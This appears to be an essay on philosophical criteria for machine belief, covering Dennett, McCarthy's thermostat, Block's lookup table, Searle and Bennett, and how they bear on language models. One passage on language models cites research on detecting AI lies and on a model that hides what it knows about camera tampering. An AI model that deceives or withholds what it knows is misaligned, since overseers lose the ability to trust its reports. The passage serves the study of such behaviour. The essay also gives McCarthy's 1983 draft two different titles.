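# Thermostats, Lookup Tables and Predictive Criteria for Machine Belief

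## Belief as what makes a system predictable

In philosophy, to believe something, such as that there is milk in the fridge, is to take it to be true. People routinely attribute beliefs to one another and, with less confidence, to infants, animals and machines. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such an attribution correct. Realists think it depends on what is inside the believer, so a complete science of the brain could in principle settle whether somebody believes there is milk in the fridge, even if that person refused to talk. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs an observer would have to attribute to it to make sense of what it does.

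The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account along interpretationist lines in *True Believers* (1981), although he thought it a mistake to choose between the two camps. He argued that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by adopting a particular strategy of prediction and checking how well it works. Critics reply that this makes it far too easy to count as having beliefs, since a thermostat seems to qualify, as does an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies. The dispute has also had practical importance since fluent language models arrived, because the people who build and test them want to know what the models believe and have no agreed way of finding out.

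### Three stances

Dennett compared three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.

An observer taking the design stance ignores physical detail and assumes that a thing has a certain design and will behave accordingly. Almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The design stance works only for designed behaviour, however, so predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

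An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a person playing against a chess computer can predict that it will not take a knight by assuming that it knows the capture would lose its rook and that it wants to keep the rook. The player does not need to know how the program or the circuits work.

The chess prediction breaks down into steps:

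1. Decide to treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose. Here that means the position on the board, the rules, and what follows from taking the knight.
3. Work out what it ought to want: to win, and therefore to keep its rook.
4. Ask what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that. The computer will leave the knight alone.

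Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a system ought to believe and desire. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If someone loads a gun in plain view of another person, the observer attributes to that person the belief that the gun is loaded, but not a belief about the ratio of spectacles to trousers in the room, which was just as visible but of no interest. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe something because he rightly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. For desires, the observer starts from a familiar list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adds whatever the system believes to be a means to those ends. The observer also begins by assuming that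 the system is perfectly rational, meaning that it is consistent and sees all the implications of its beliefs, then lowers that standard as its behaviour requires.

Attributing beliefs and desires can produce impressive predictions from little information. Dennett imagines a listener who hears Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The listener can predict that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A physicist would need an enormous amount of information about engines, road junctions and muscles to make the same prediction. Intentional predictions like this one are generally coarse. Someone who knows a politician's beliefs and desires may be very sure which side he will take, but cannot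 derive his exact words.

### The criterion

Dennett used this strategy to define a true believer as a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". The predictions must succeed by more than luck, and there must be a great many of them. On his account, believing that the boiler is on means being such a system and having that belief appear in the most predictive interpretation of what the system does. The more general claim, which can be called the *predictive criterion*, is that a system has a belief if attributing that belief is part of the best way to predict its behaviour.

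Under Dennett's test, a system has beliefs only if the intentional stance is the best way to predict its behaviour, so a correct prediction is not enough. Dennett considered the lectern in front of him, which could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, and he had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit. Because the intentional stance adds no predictive power, Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer. He also denied that the test makes belief a matter of taste. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed if they did is a fact about the system.

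*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a more recent wording from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. It says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The "only if" half would exclude believers whose behaviour reveals nothing about their beliefs, such as a person with complete paralysis. The argument over thermostats and stored conversations concerns the "if" half, the claim that successful prediction is enough.

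Dennett wrote in a 1988 summary of his book on the intentional stance (abstract in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*) that any system one can predict and explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

### Two complaints

Philosophers call a criterion of this sort over-liberal when it attributes beliefs to things that have none. The term covers two quite different complaints.

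One objection is that the criterion attributes beliefs to systems that seem too simple to have them. A thermostat turns off the boiler when the room reaches the set temperature, and one can predict this by supposing that it wants the room at twenty degrees and believes that the room has reached that temperature. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to call such states beliefs, and Dennett accepts about half a dozen of them, half in jest. To most people this sounds like a figure of speech. The device does one thing in response to one quantity, and an engineer can describe all of its behaviour in a sentence without mentioning belief. The objection rests on how little the thermostat does, not on its internal mechanism.

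A natural reply is to insist on "voluminously" and require far more behaviour, of far more kinds. This would also exclude somewhat cleverer devices, such as ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by spotting key words, so if a user mentioned a father, it would reply with a stock question about the user's father. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, worries that a purely behavioural notion of desire would let one say that ELIZA in some sense wants to know more about the person typing. But ELIZA rarely fooled for long anyone who set out to probe it, because a demanding observer can find remarks it doesn't answer convincingly.

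The other complaint concerns a machine whose behaviour never fails, and it relies on the idea of a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output. The multiplication table taught in schools is one example. A child can find seven times eight by reading the entry where row seven meets column eight, which is 56, without multiplying anything. A child who has learned long multiplication can calculate the same answers. A table for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and one for all pairs of numbers of up to ten digits has 10^20, while the written instructions for long multiplication stay the same length. Within the table's range, though, someone who sees only the questions and answers can't tell which method produced them. The table and the procedure have the same *input-output function*, the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, but they differ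 in *mechanism*, the process that produces each output.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a lookup table for conversation, now generally known as Blockhead. Programmers store a sensible continuation for every exchange that could take place within, say, an hour, and the machine only looks up the right entry. It answers whatever anyone types as well as a person would. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. His target was a behavioural definition of intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason, and not Dennett's definition of belief. But the example extends easily to belief, since one could predict the machine's replies very well by supposing that it believed what it typed, yet a thing without any thought presumably has no beliefs.

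This objection is to the system's internal workings, not its behaviour, which is as rich as anyone could require.

A repair for one complaint may therefore do nothing about the other. If a defender of the predictive criterion demands varied, flexible behaviour in thousands of situations, the thermostat no longer counts as having beliefs. Block's machine still does, because by construction it passes any conversational test that a human being would pass within the time limit. Ruling that a system which merely finds stored answers has no beliefs would exclude Block's machine but not the thermostat, which works by a metal strip bending as the room warms.

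A rule that denies beliefs to lookup tables has to be about how a device works. If it were about whether behaviour can be written down as a table, it would exclude people as well as thermostats. A thermostat's table has two rows, "too cold, boiler on" and "warm enough, boiler off". Block himself argued that a being with senses and brain like ours can distinguish only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a finite time, so in principle one could also write down a person's behaviour for the next hour as a table.

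Requiring internal representation doesn't exclude both the thermostat and the lookup table either. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, that theories of representation have converged on two main conditions. An internal state must reliably carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. The thermostat does rather well on these conditions, since its bent strip carries information about the temperature and the bending switches the boiler. Anyone who wants to exclude it will have to add a condition about richness or complexity, which returns the argument to the complaint about simplicity.

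### What a language model is, and why a criterion is needed

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Millière and Buckner describe how engineers make one. The program is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers, whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one, given all the tokens so far. To train the network, engineers run it on real text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly so that it would have given that token a higher probability. After a great many repetitions, the network gives a high probability to "be" as the continuation of "To be or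 not to". To generate text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs again on the longer sequence.

The corpus for this first stage often contains trillions of words. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

Nobody writes facts into a language model's program. If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it does so because of the parameter values it acquired in training. An engineer can print out all of those values and will not find an entry that reads "Paris is the capital of France". The training objective also doesn't determine how the model produces the answer. A network could improve its score by storing passages, learning which words tend to follow which, or working the answer out. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model trained to predict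 the next token can do nothing else.

So even complete access to a model's parameters does not settle what it believes. The usual approach, according to EleutherAI's overview *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is some version of asking the model what it thinks. But the answer is more generated text, and it may leave out what the model has picked up. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in a report also called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a model that "knows" a camera has been tampered with while the pictures it predicts look fine. Saying that such a model knows something it does not report requires a standard for knowing other than its reports.

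Research on dishonest models has the same need. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the same words can be a lie from one system and an honest mistake from another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing a lie detector for language models requires examples labeled honest or deceptive, and that these labels depend on claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Suppose a model asserts something under one prompt and contradicts it under another. It may be lying, or the second prompt may have changed what it believes, in which case the contradiction is sincere. The researchers suspect that for current models there may sometimes be no determinate answer.

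Smolin and Wilder have applied the predictive criterion directly, without saying whether it is the right account of belief. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for chronic kidney disease, and used 16 different prompts for each case. They asked for a probability in some prompts and a decision in others, stating the stakes of the decision in one of several equivalent ways. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when the probability *p* of disease is above one third. An agent that maximizes its expected score should therefore make the same choices when instructed to screen whenever the probability exceeds one third. From a model's answers to some of the prompts, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for its degree of belief that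 the patient is ill, and used it to predict the model's answers to the others.

The method had to avoid a version of the lectern problem, because one number can encode any behaviour if the rule connecting it to the answers can take any form. It therefore required, among other things, that a higher degree of belief always make the corresponding action more likely. Even with these restrictions, it predicted the most capable models well. Its predictions for these models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they put cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Scores for weaker models were much lower, and those models' choices often shifted when the same decision was presented as a bet.

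This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to the best current models helps an observer predict what they do, at least in one-off decisions of this kind. It cannot answer Block's objection, because Smolin and Wilder worked from outputs alone, and a lookup table that stored the same answers to the same prompts would have earned the same scores. They leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

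## The view that thermostats have simple beliefs

A defender of the predictive criterion can accept the conclusion of the thermostat objection and reply that thermostats do have beliefs, but only a few, and that having them amounts to very little. McCarthy (1979) argued for this position at length in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He admitted that he used the thermostat partly to provoke people who regard talk of machine beliefs as sloppy thinking. But he also thought the ascription was legitimate, and that using such a simple device made it easier to see what ascribing a belief involves.

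### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and leaves it as it is in between. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, when the thermostat believes the room is too cold or too hot, it signals this to the furnace.

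He denied that the thermostat has any opinion about whether the heat is on, about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo. In his view, it also has no beliefs about its own beliefs and does not understand the concept of "too cold". The sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the person describing the thermostat, who can use it to label one of the device's states without supposing that the device contains anything like a sentence.

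This list is based on a general method. McCarthy thought it impossible to define, for all machines at once, which physical state counts as which belief, so he proposed criteria for judging whole assignments of beliefs instead. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. A good assignment *B* gives the machine consistent beliefs, including the more obvious consequences of those beliefs. Under such an assignment, the beliefs change for sensible reasons, such as a new observation, and the machine mostly does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two assignments account for the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

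The thermostat's three beliefs do well by these standards, since they are consistent, arise from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. There is no reason to ascribe beliefs to a stone, because it does nothing that beliefs would explain. Complexity does not determine whether to ascribe beliefs to a system, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is more complicated than a thermostat.

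He also advised people to ascribe each mental quality separately, rather than define a mind and then check which machines have one. His draft article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) explains that a definition requiring most human mental qualities would have excluded every machine then in existence, and people would have lost the benefit of using everyday psychology to understand machines. His view is therefore liberal about which machines can have some mental quality, but requires strict evidence for any particular one.

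People already treat animals this way. When someone says that the dog wants to go out, the remark is informative because it relates what the dog has done to what it is likely to do next. McCarthy (1983) pointed out in *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* that the speaker is not claiming that the dog knows it is a dog, or that it knows what it wants.

### Why bother, if an engineer understands the device?

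McCarthy agreed that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat. His general reasons for ascribing them concerned a harder case, a computer program for which the observer has the complete listing and whose behaviour one could therefore work out by simulation. He gave six:

1. The program's state at a given moment is usually not directly observable, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what the observer does know about it.
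2. Simulation may be a billion times too slow, or the observer may lack the necessary details about the environment. A prediction from beliefs may need no computer at all.
3. Beliefs may support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. They may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with finding faults.
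6. They may be the best way to describe how one program differs from another.

All six are about the limits of the observer's knowledge, as McCarthy acknowledged. They apply only weakly to a thermostat, and he conceded that the intellectual benefit of ascribing beliefs to one is modest. He found some benefit in the fact that thermostats measure and represent temperature by many different mechanisms, while the three beliefs stay the same across all of them. Describing a thermostat by its beliefs therefore captures what it has in common with other thermostats, which an account of one particular metal strip would leave out.

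He also described a fault in his own house, where the upstairs rooms were too hot. He guessed that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong, because a valve had stuck. They were reasonable things to check, although a plumber could have made the same guesses by asking whether either sensor was reading low.

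An engineer's knowledge raises an awkward question for anyone who thinks that belief depends on how useful it is to ascribe it. In a discussion note, *Small Intentional Systems* (1979), McCarthy observed that a repairman can treat a thermostat as a designed mechanism, while a householder may know too little to treat it as anything but an agent. He thought a theory would be very awkward if it allowed the householder to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat but forbade this once the householder had studied its design.

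Dennett made a similar point with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians understood human beings as thoroughly as engineers understand thermostats, and could predict every human movement from physics. People would still have beliefs. So being able to predict a thermostat's behavior without ascribing beliefs to it is not enough to show that it has none.

### Starting the number system at two

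McCarthy's best-known defence of such a trivial case is a comparison with arithmetic, which he first made in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). Dennett's strategy requires a fairly complete set of beliefs and desires, but McCarthy thought that much more partial sets were reasonable, and he doubted that a system must have goals to have beliefs. He suspected that Dennett had set the standard high to persuade behaviourists that the intentional stance was worth using, and likened this to starting the number system with 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful.

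McCarthy later explained his comparison with numbers. People don't need a number system to count no things or one thing, but mathematicians found that the system makes most sense when it includes zero and one. In his other 1983 draft, the thermostat corresponds to one and a stone to zero.

The analogy with zero explains why a theory might include cases that nobody would have invented it to describe. Zero gives three minus three an answer, so arithmetic needs no exception for that case. Similarly, a theory that counts a thermostat's states as beliefs can apply the same rules as an engineer adds more sensors. But zero is useful because it makes the rest of arithmetic simpler, and McCarthy had only sketched the theory of belief that thermostats were supposed to simplify. He called his paper exploratory and its criteria vague. Someone could also accept the whole formal theory, including its treatment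 of thermostats, and use the word "belief" only for the more complex systems it covers.

The criteria also have a gap. The preference for fewer beliefs compares assignments of beliefs with each other, but it doesn't compare the best assignment with a description that mentions no beliefs, such as the engineer's single sentence about when the heat goes on and off. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made that comparison a condition of belief.

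McCarthy was unsure how simple a thing could be and still have beliefs. One could regard a book as believing the sentences printed in it, and a long enough text would probably have only one sensible interpretation. But a book never changes, and he preferred to reserve judgment until there was a better theory.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought the whole approach was mistaken. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) mainly argues against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. Its famous example is a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. Searle also quotes McCarthy's statement that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and asks readers to take it literally.

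Searle argued that if thermostats literally had beliefs, this would ruin artificial intelligence as a science of the mind. Such a science has to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and a theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats can't do that: "For now the mind is everywhere." He also held that the study of the mind begins with certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this point, not arguing for it.

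Searle did offer two supporting points. First, he argued that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that nothing about a thermostat corresponds to these qualities. Second, he explained why people attribute knowledge to tools. Tools are extensions of human purposes, so it is natural to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle considered this a metaphor, not evidence that the door knows anything.

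In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misunderstood him, and that he had never claimed all machinery has beliefs, including telephones, light switches and calculators. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when they are the best way to express what somebody knows about it and they satisfy criteria like those in his 1979 paper. He thought thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. This explanation makes proper use of ideas the child already has.

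The reply is fair about how widely the view attributes belief. McCarthy had written about "most machines capable of problem solving performance", which Searle turned into most of the machines in the room. The view denies beliefs to stones, cars and telephones, so it does not put the mind everywhere.

The candle example, however, supports McCarthy's case less than he supposed. Searle could agree that the child understands the warning and uses it to make a correct prediction, because a good metaphor can make that possible. McCarthy also didn't explain why a state that can't be held with more or less confidence should count as a belief. His policy of ascribing mental qualities one at a time implies that confidence is a separate quality, so a machine could have beliefs without it. Searle's list implies that a state with none of the listed features is not a belief. Both accept that the description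 is useful, so its usefulness can't settle their disagreement.

### How Dennett takes away the thermostat's content and puts it back

Dennett's discussion in "True Believers" goes further, because it also describes what a thermostat lacks. Going along with what he calls the gag, he grants the thermostat half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. The beliefs are about whether the room is too hot or too cold, whether the boiler is running, and what to do when the room needs warming.

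This goes beyond McCarthy's account, in which the thermostat has no belief about whether the heat is on. McCarthy was unsure whether three beliefs were better than a slightly richer set, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. So even two sympathetic observers attribute different beliefs to one of the simplest machines there is.

Dennett then withdraws most of what he has granted. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so at most it believes that some quantity *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that if it wants *A* to be more *F* it should do *K*. The letters are placeholders because an engineer could attach the same control mechanism to a float and a valve to regulate the water in a tank, or to other equipment to regulate the speed of a train. The mechanism itself would not have to change, so nothing inside it makes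 its states about temperature. They are about a particular room and boiler only because someone has connected the mechanism to them.

In the next stage he fills in the blanks by adding to the device. He gives it more ways of finding out about the temperature:

- an eye that can spot people huddled and shivering;
- an ear, so that someone can tell it how cold it is;
- some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.

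He also has the device choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The device can now reach each internal state from several kinds of evidence and use that state as a premise in several kinds of reasoning.

Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. The original mechanism would work equally well on a water tank, but a system that looks for shivering people and buys heating oil would be useless there. In Dennett's more formal terms, fewer and fewer interpretations of the system's internal states are satisfactory, until in practice only one remains, although in principle there could always be others. At that point, he says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

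A comparison with codebreaking, which Dennett credits to McCarthy, illustrates this. A coded message of three different letters, each standing for some other letter, could mean "cat", "dog" or any other word of three different letters. A page-long message almost never has two unrelated solutions. The thermostat's behaviour, like the three-letter message, fits many interpretations, which may be why even people who think it has beliefs disagree about what they are.

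The constraint works in both directions. If the rich device is in a particular state, only a very specific environment will suit it. If someone moves it to a different environment, its senses will register the change and put it into a different state. According to Dennett, people mean this close fit when they say that a system represents its environment. He can therefore ascribe beliefs to a thing before finding representations inside it. When the intentional stance works, he looks for internal states to interpret as representations, and they count as representations because of their role in regulating the behaviour.

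People are at the far end of the same series. Even their beliefs depend partly on where they are, as Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth suggests. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like this one except for some difference its inhabitants cannot detect, such as the chemical composition of what they call water. A person who was instantly swapped with a double there would not notice. So a person's belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in their own cellar because that is the one they are connected to, and the same sort of reason applies to the thermostat. But a thermostat would work in very different surroundings, whereas a person would react at once to anything except a near-perfect copy of Earth.

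This is why Dennett finds "no magic moment" between the thermostat and a system that really represents the world. Every device in the series represents its surroundings to some degree, and each representation is a little more demanding than the last. But he adds that the differences of degree are so great that understanding how a simple system works inside helps very little in understanding a human being.

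### Whether a difference of degree answers Searle

Dennett's account distinguishes minds from thermostats by how few other environments would suit a mind. That difference remains even though there is no exact point where belief begins. Basketball players are taller than jockeys, even though there is no exact height at which people become tall. So Searle's charge that such a theory has lost its subject fails against Dennett.

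Searle's other charge, that thermostats have no beliefs at all, is harder to answer in this way. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he claimed that a programmed computer has no understanding, not even partial understanding, and he would say the same about a thermostat's beliefs. Belief could have vague boundaries and thermostats could still have none, just as a man can have no hair even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs he must lose to be bald.

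The argument from gradual steps can also run in the opposite direction. If a thermostat has no beliefs, and no single addition creates any, then nothing at the end of the series has beliefs, including people. This conclusion is absurd, so anyone who thinks a thermostat has no beliefs will infer that belief begins somewhere in the series, suddenly or by degrees. Dennett doesn't need this inference because, by his criterion, the thermostat already has a small share of belief. His account of degrees therefore shows that the predictive criterion can handle thermostats without absurdity, but it isn't an independent reason to accept the criterion.

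Searle had also already rejected the idea that senses and actions would give a machine beliefs. Suppose the man with the Chinese rules sits inside a robot. Unknown to him, some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some he hands out move the robot's arms. He still understands only the rules, and Searle concludes that the robot has no beliefs or other such states. McCarthy answered the original version of the example by distinguishing the man from the process he carries out. He argued that the process may understand Chinese even though the man does not, if certain other conditions are met.

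The robot example does not affect Dennett's measure, because the robot would be just as useless for regulating a water tank if it had a man inside it instead of a computer. Dennett's additions explain why a state is about heat and not about water, but they will not persuade someone who doubts that the state is a belief.

The two agree more about the plain thermostat than their language suggests. Dennett says that it has no concept of heat, that its states have meaning only "of a sort", and that beliefs about heat come much later in the series. His definition of a true believer also requires voluminous behaviour, which the thermostat hardly has. Both men would therefore deny that it believes the room is cold in the way a shivering person does. They disagree about whether it has a very small amount of what that person has.

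### What follows from such a small belief

A person who believes that the room is too hot may open a window, take off a jumper, complain, or conclude that somebody has left the heating on. The response depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. An observer who attributes the same belief to a thermostat can infer little more than that it will turn off the heat.

The observer can also explain one kind of mistake. McCarthy quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. From this description, the owner can tell what will go wrong and how to prevent it. McCarthy also wanted to say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone to repair it. The observer can't use that belief to predict what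 the furnace will do now, only what it would do if the wires were reconnected.

Much of what people normally infer from a belief does not apply to the thermostat. It does no reasoning, so one can't assume that it will draw even an obvious conclusion. It has no beliefs about itself, and nothing about its three states suggests that it understands anything or deserves moral consideration.

The same restraint applies to more capable machines. McCarthy thought Dennett had credited the chess programs of the 1970s with too much, since their beliefs were almost all about particular positions. These programs could work out that a particular capture would lose a rook, but they could not represent general facts about chess, such as that pressure on a backward pawn may cramp the opponent's game. A player who inferred from their good moves that they had general chess knowledge would have misjudged their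 weaknesses.

Under his criteria, a machine's assertions also count among its beliefs, unless the observer ascribes to it a goal that involves lying.

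## The view that belief must predict more than a simpler description

A defender of the predictive criterion can also deny that thermostats have beliefs by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system predict its behaviour better than any simpler description does. A dog would probably pass this test, and a thermostat would probably fail. The main difficulty is deciding which descriptions to compare.

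### What is wrong with the lectern

Dennett rejected the idea that his lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilized world, because it predicted nothing new and he had tailored it to fit the lectern's behaviour. Suppose someone pushes the lectern to the back of the room. If it believes that the centre is at the front, it ought to return. It doesn't, so the observer has to say that it now believes the centre is at the back, or that it no longer cares. An observer who can always make such adjustments will never find any behaviour that counts against the attribution.

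Bennett, in *Reading minds in behaviour*, suggested two constraints as a principled protection against such trade-offs. The observer should connect an animal's beliefs to its surroundings, using a theory of what it can sense. The observer should also assume that the animal's desires stay fairly constant unless its condition changes. For example, an animal that wanted food an hour ago still wants it, unless it has eaten since.

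Researchers who study artificial agents face the same problem. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that one can treat a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, or a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees. They conclude that an observer needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Calling the choice arbitrary seems too strong for someone whose purpose is prediction, since that purpose is a reason to prefer some principles to others.

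A working thermostat has neither of the lectern's faults. The observer attributes a desire for 68 degrees to it once and can then predict what it will do on any day of the year. A householder who knows nothing about the switch learns something from that attribution. Excluding the thermostat therefore requires comparing the belief account with other descriptions of the device, rather than with what a particular observer already knew.

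### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett proposed such a comparison in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He asked why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its thoughts when chemistry offers deeper and more precise explanations. His preferred answer was that belief talk groups together behaviours that a chemical account would leave unrelated, a requirement he called the unity condition. Another possible answer is that people often don't know the chemistry, but that makes belief a substitute for missing knowledge.

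His example of something that fails this test is an aquatic animal that waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. The movement may well get it food, but saying that the animal wants food doesn't help an observer predict any more of its behaviour, because a single sentence linking that kind of stimulus to that kind of movement already covers every case.

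Now consider an animal that gets food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. Bennett required two things before an observer could say that it acts because it thinks it will get food:

- The environments in which it behaves this way have only one thing in common, which is that the animal can do something there that will bring it food.
- The movements it makes have only one thing in common, which is that they result in its getting food.

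If all the environments shared a particular smell, the observer could mention the smell instead and would not need the idea of getting food. The same would be true if all the movements shared a particular feature.

This first version fits only an animal that never makes mistakes. Suppose a fox digs at a burrow that smells of rabbit, but the rabbit has gone. Nothing the fox can do there will bring it food, so the episode doesn't belong to the class, although the fox is plainly looking for a meal. Bennett therefore introduced a *comparison set* for each episode. It contains the environments that are relevantly similar to the actual one, given what the animal can perceive, and in which it can get food. In the amended version, the animal moves in a way that would probably bring it food if its actual environment belonged to that set. Digging usually works at burrows that smell like this one, so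 the fox's behaviour qualifies, and the observer can say that it wrongly believed there was a rabbit inside.

Bennett thought that any account of belief must allow for error. If a creature could be neither mistaken nor ignorant, "it believes that there is a rabbit" would mean no more than "there is a rabbit".

The rest of an animal's behaviour can also show whether it has made a mistake. In another of his cases, an animal catches flies but occasionally eats a fly-sized piece of bark. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may simply eat anything small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways, and passes up other chances to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

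Bennett (1991), in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, applied the condition to the thermostat. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. Since a single physical rule matches the single belief-and-desire account, Bennett rejected the belief account as false, though perhaps stimulating. He accepted that satisfying the condition is a matter of degree, but held that some things satisfy it too little to count as having beliefs. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which looks for shivering people and buys its own fuel, would have a much better claim to beliefs, because no single rule about a switch covers what it does.

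### Counting the bits

To illustrate the comparison, suppose an observer records whether a thermostat's switch is open or closed at 1,000 successive temperature readings. A plain list of the positions takes 1,000 bits. An observer who has the readings and the starting position can replace the whole list with Bennett's rule about 66 and 70 degrees. Assume the rule takes 40 bits to write down.

A description in terms of belief must still specify the temperature that the thermostat wants, how far the room may depart from it, and how the thermostat responds, which also takes about 40 bits. It also needs the general principle that the system does what it believes will achieve its goal. If that principle takes 100 bits, the belief account takes 140 bits and predicts exactly the same 1,000 positions as the 40-bit rule.

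Now suppose an animal gets food by twenty different routines, each of which links one cue to one movement. At 40 bits each, the twenty rules take 800 bits. The alternative description has three parts:

- one goal, getting food (40 bits);
- the same general principle (100 bits);
- an account of what the animal can sense and learn, from which the observer works out what it believes at any moment (say 160 bits).

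The description that attributes belief takes 300 bits in total, however many routines the animal has. With only five routines, separate rules would take 200 bits and be the better description. The belief description becomes the shorter one once the animal has eight routines.

These figures are invented, and different figures would move the crossing point. They also leave out what the observer knows about the world, such as that rabbits live in burrows and that digging opens burrows. Leaving this knowledge out is fair only if the observer needs it for other purposes.

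The goal also predicts what the animal will do in cases that the twenty rules don't cover. Suppose the animal meets a new sign of food and would have to dig to get the food, which nobody has seen it do. The goal implies that it will dig. Bennett noticed that the observer needs some reason to trust this prediction, since the animal's past successes might be twenty unrelated facts. He found two possible reasons, either of which would be enough. The animal's ancestors may have kept these mechanisms because they brought in food, which would explain why the animal has so many of them. Or the animal may learn from experience which movements bring food, in which case it has probably learned about digging while nobody was watching.

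### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a comparison of this kind into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it directly by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it is trying to achieve. The same system can have both descriptions, so they calculate how probable each one is, given the system's behaviour:

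1. List the possible devices. Each is a rule that gives the probability of the next output from everything the system has received and done so far.
2. List the possible agents. Each has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, but sometimes takes another.
3. Give every description a weight before looking at the behaviour. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its weight.
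4. Work out how probable the observed behaviour is according to the devices taken together (*D*) and the agents taken together (*A*). Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is *A*/(*A* + *D*).

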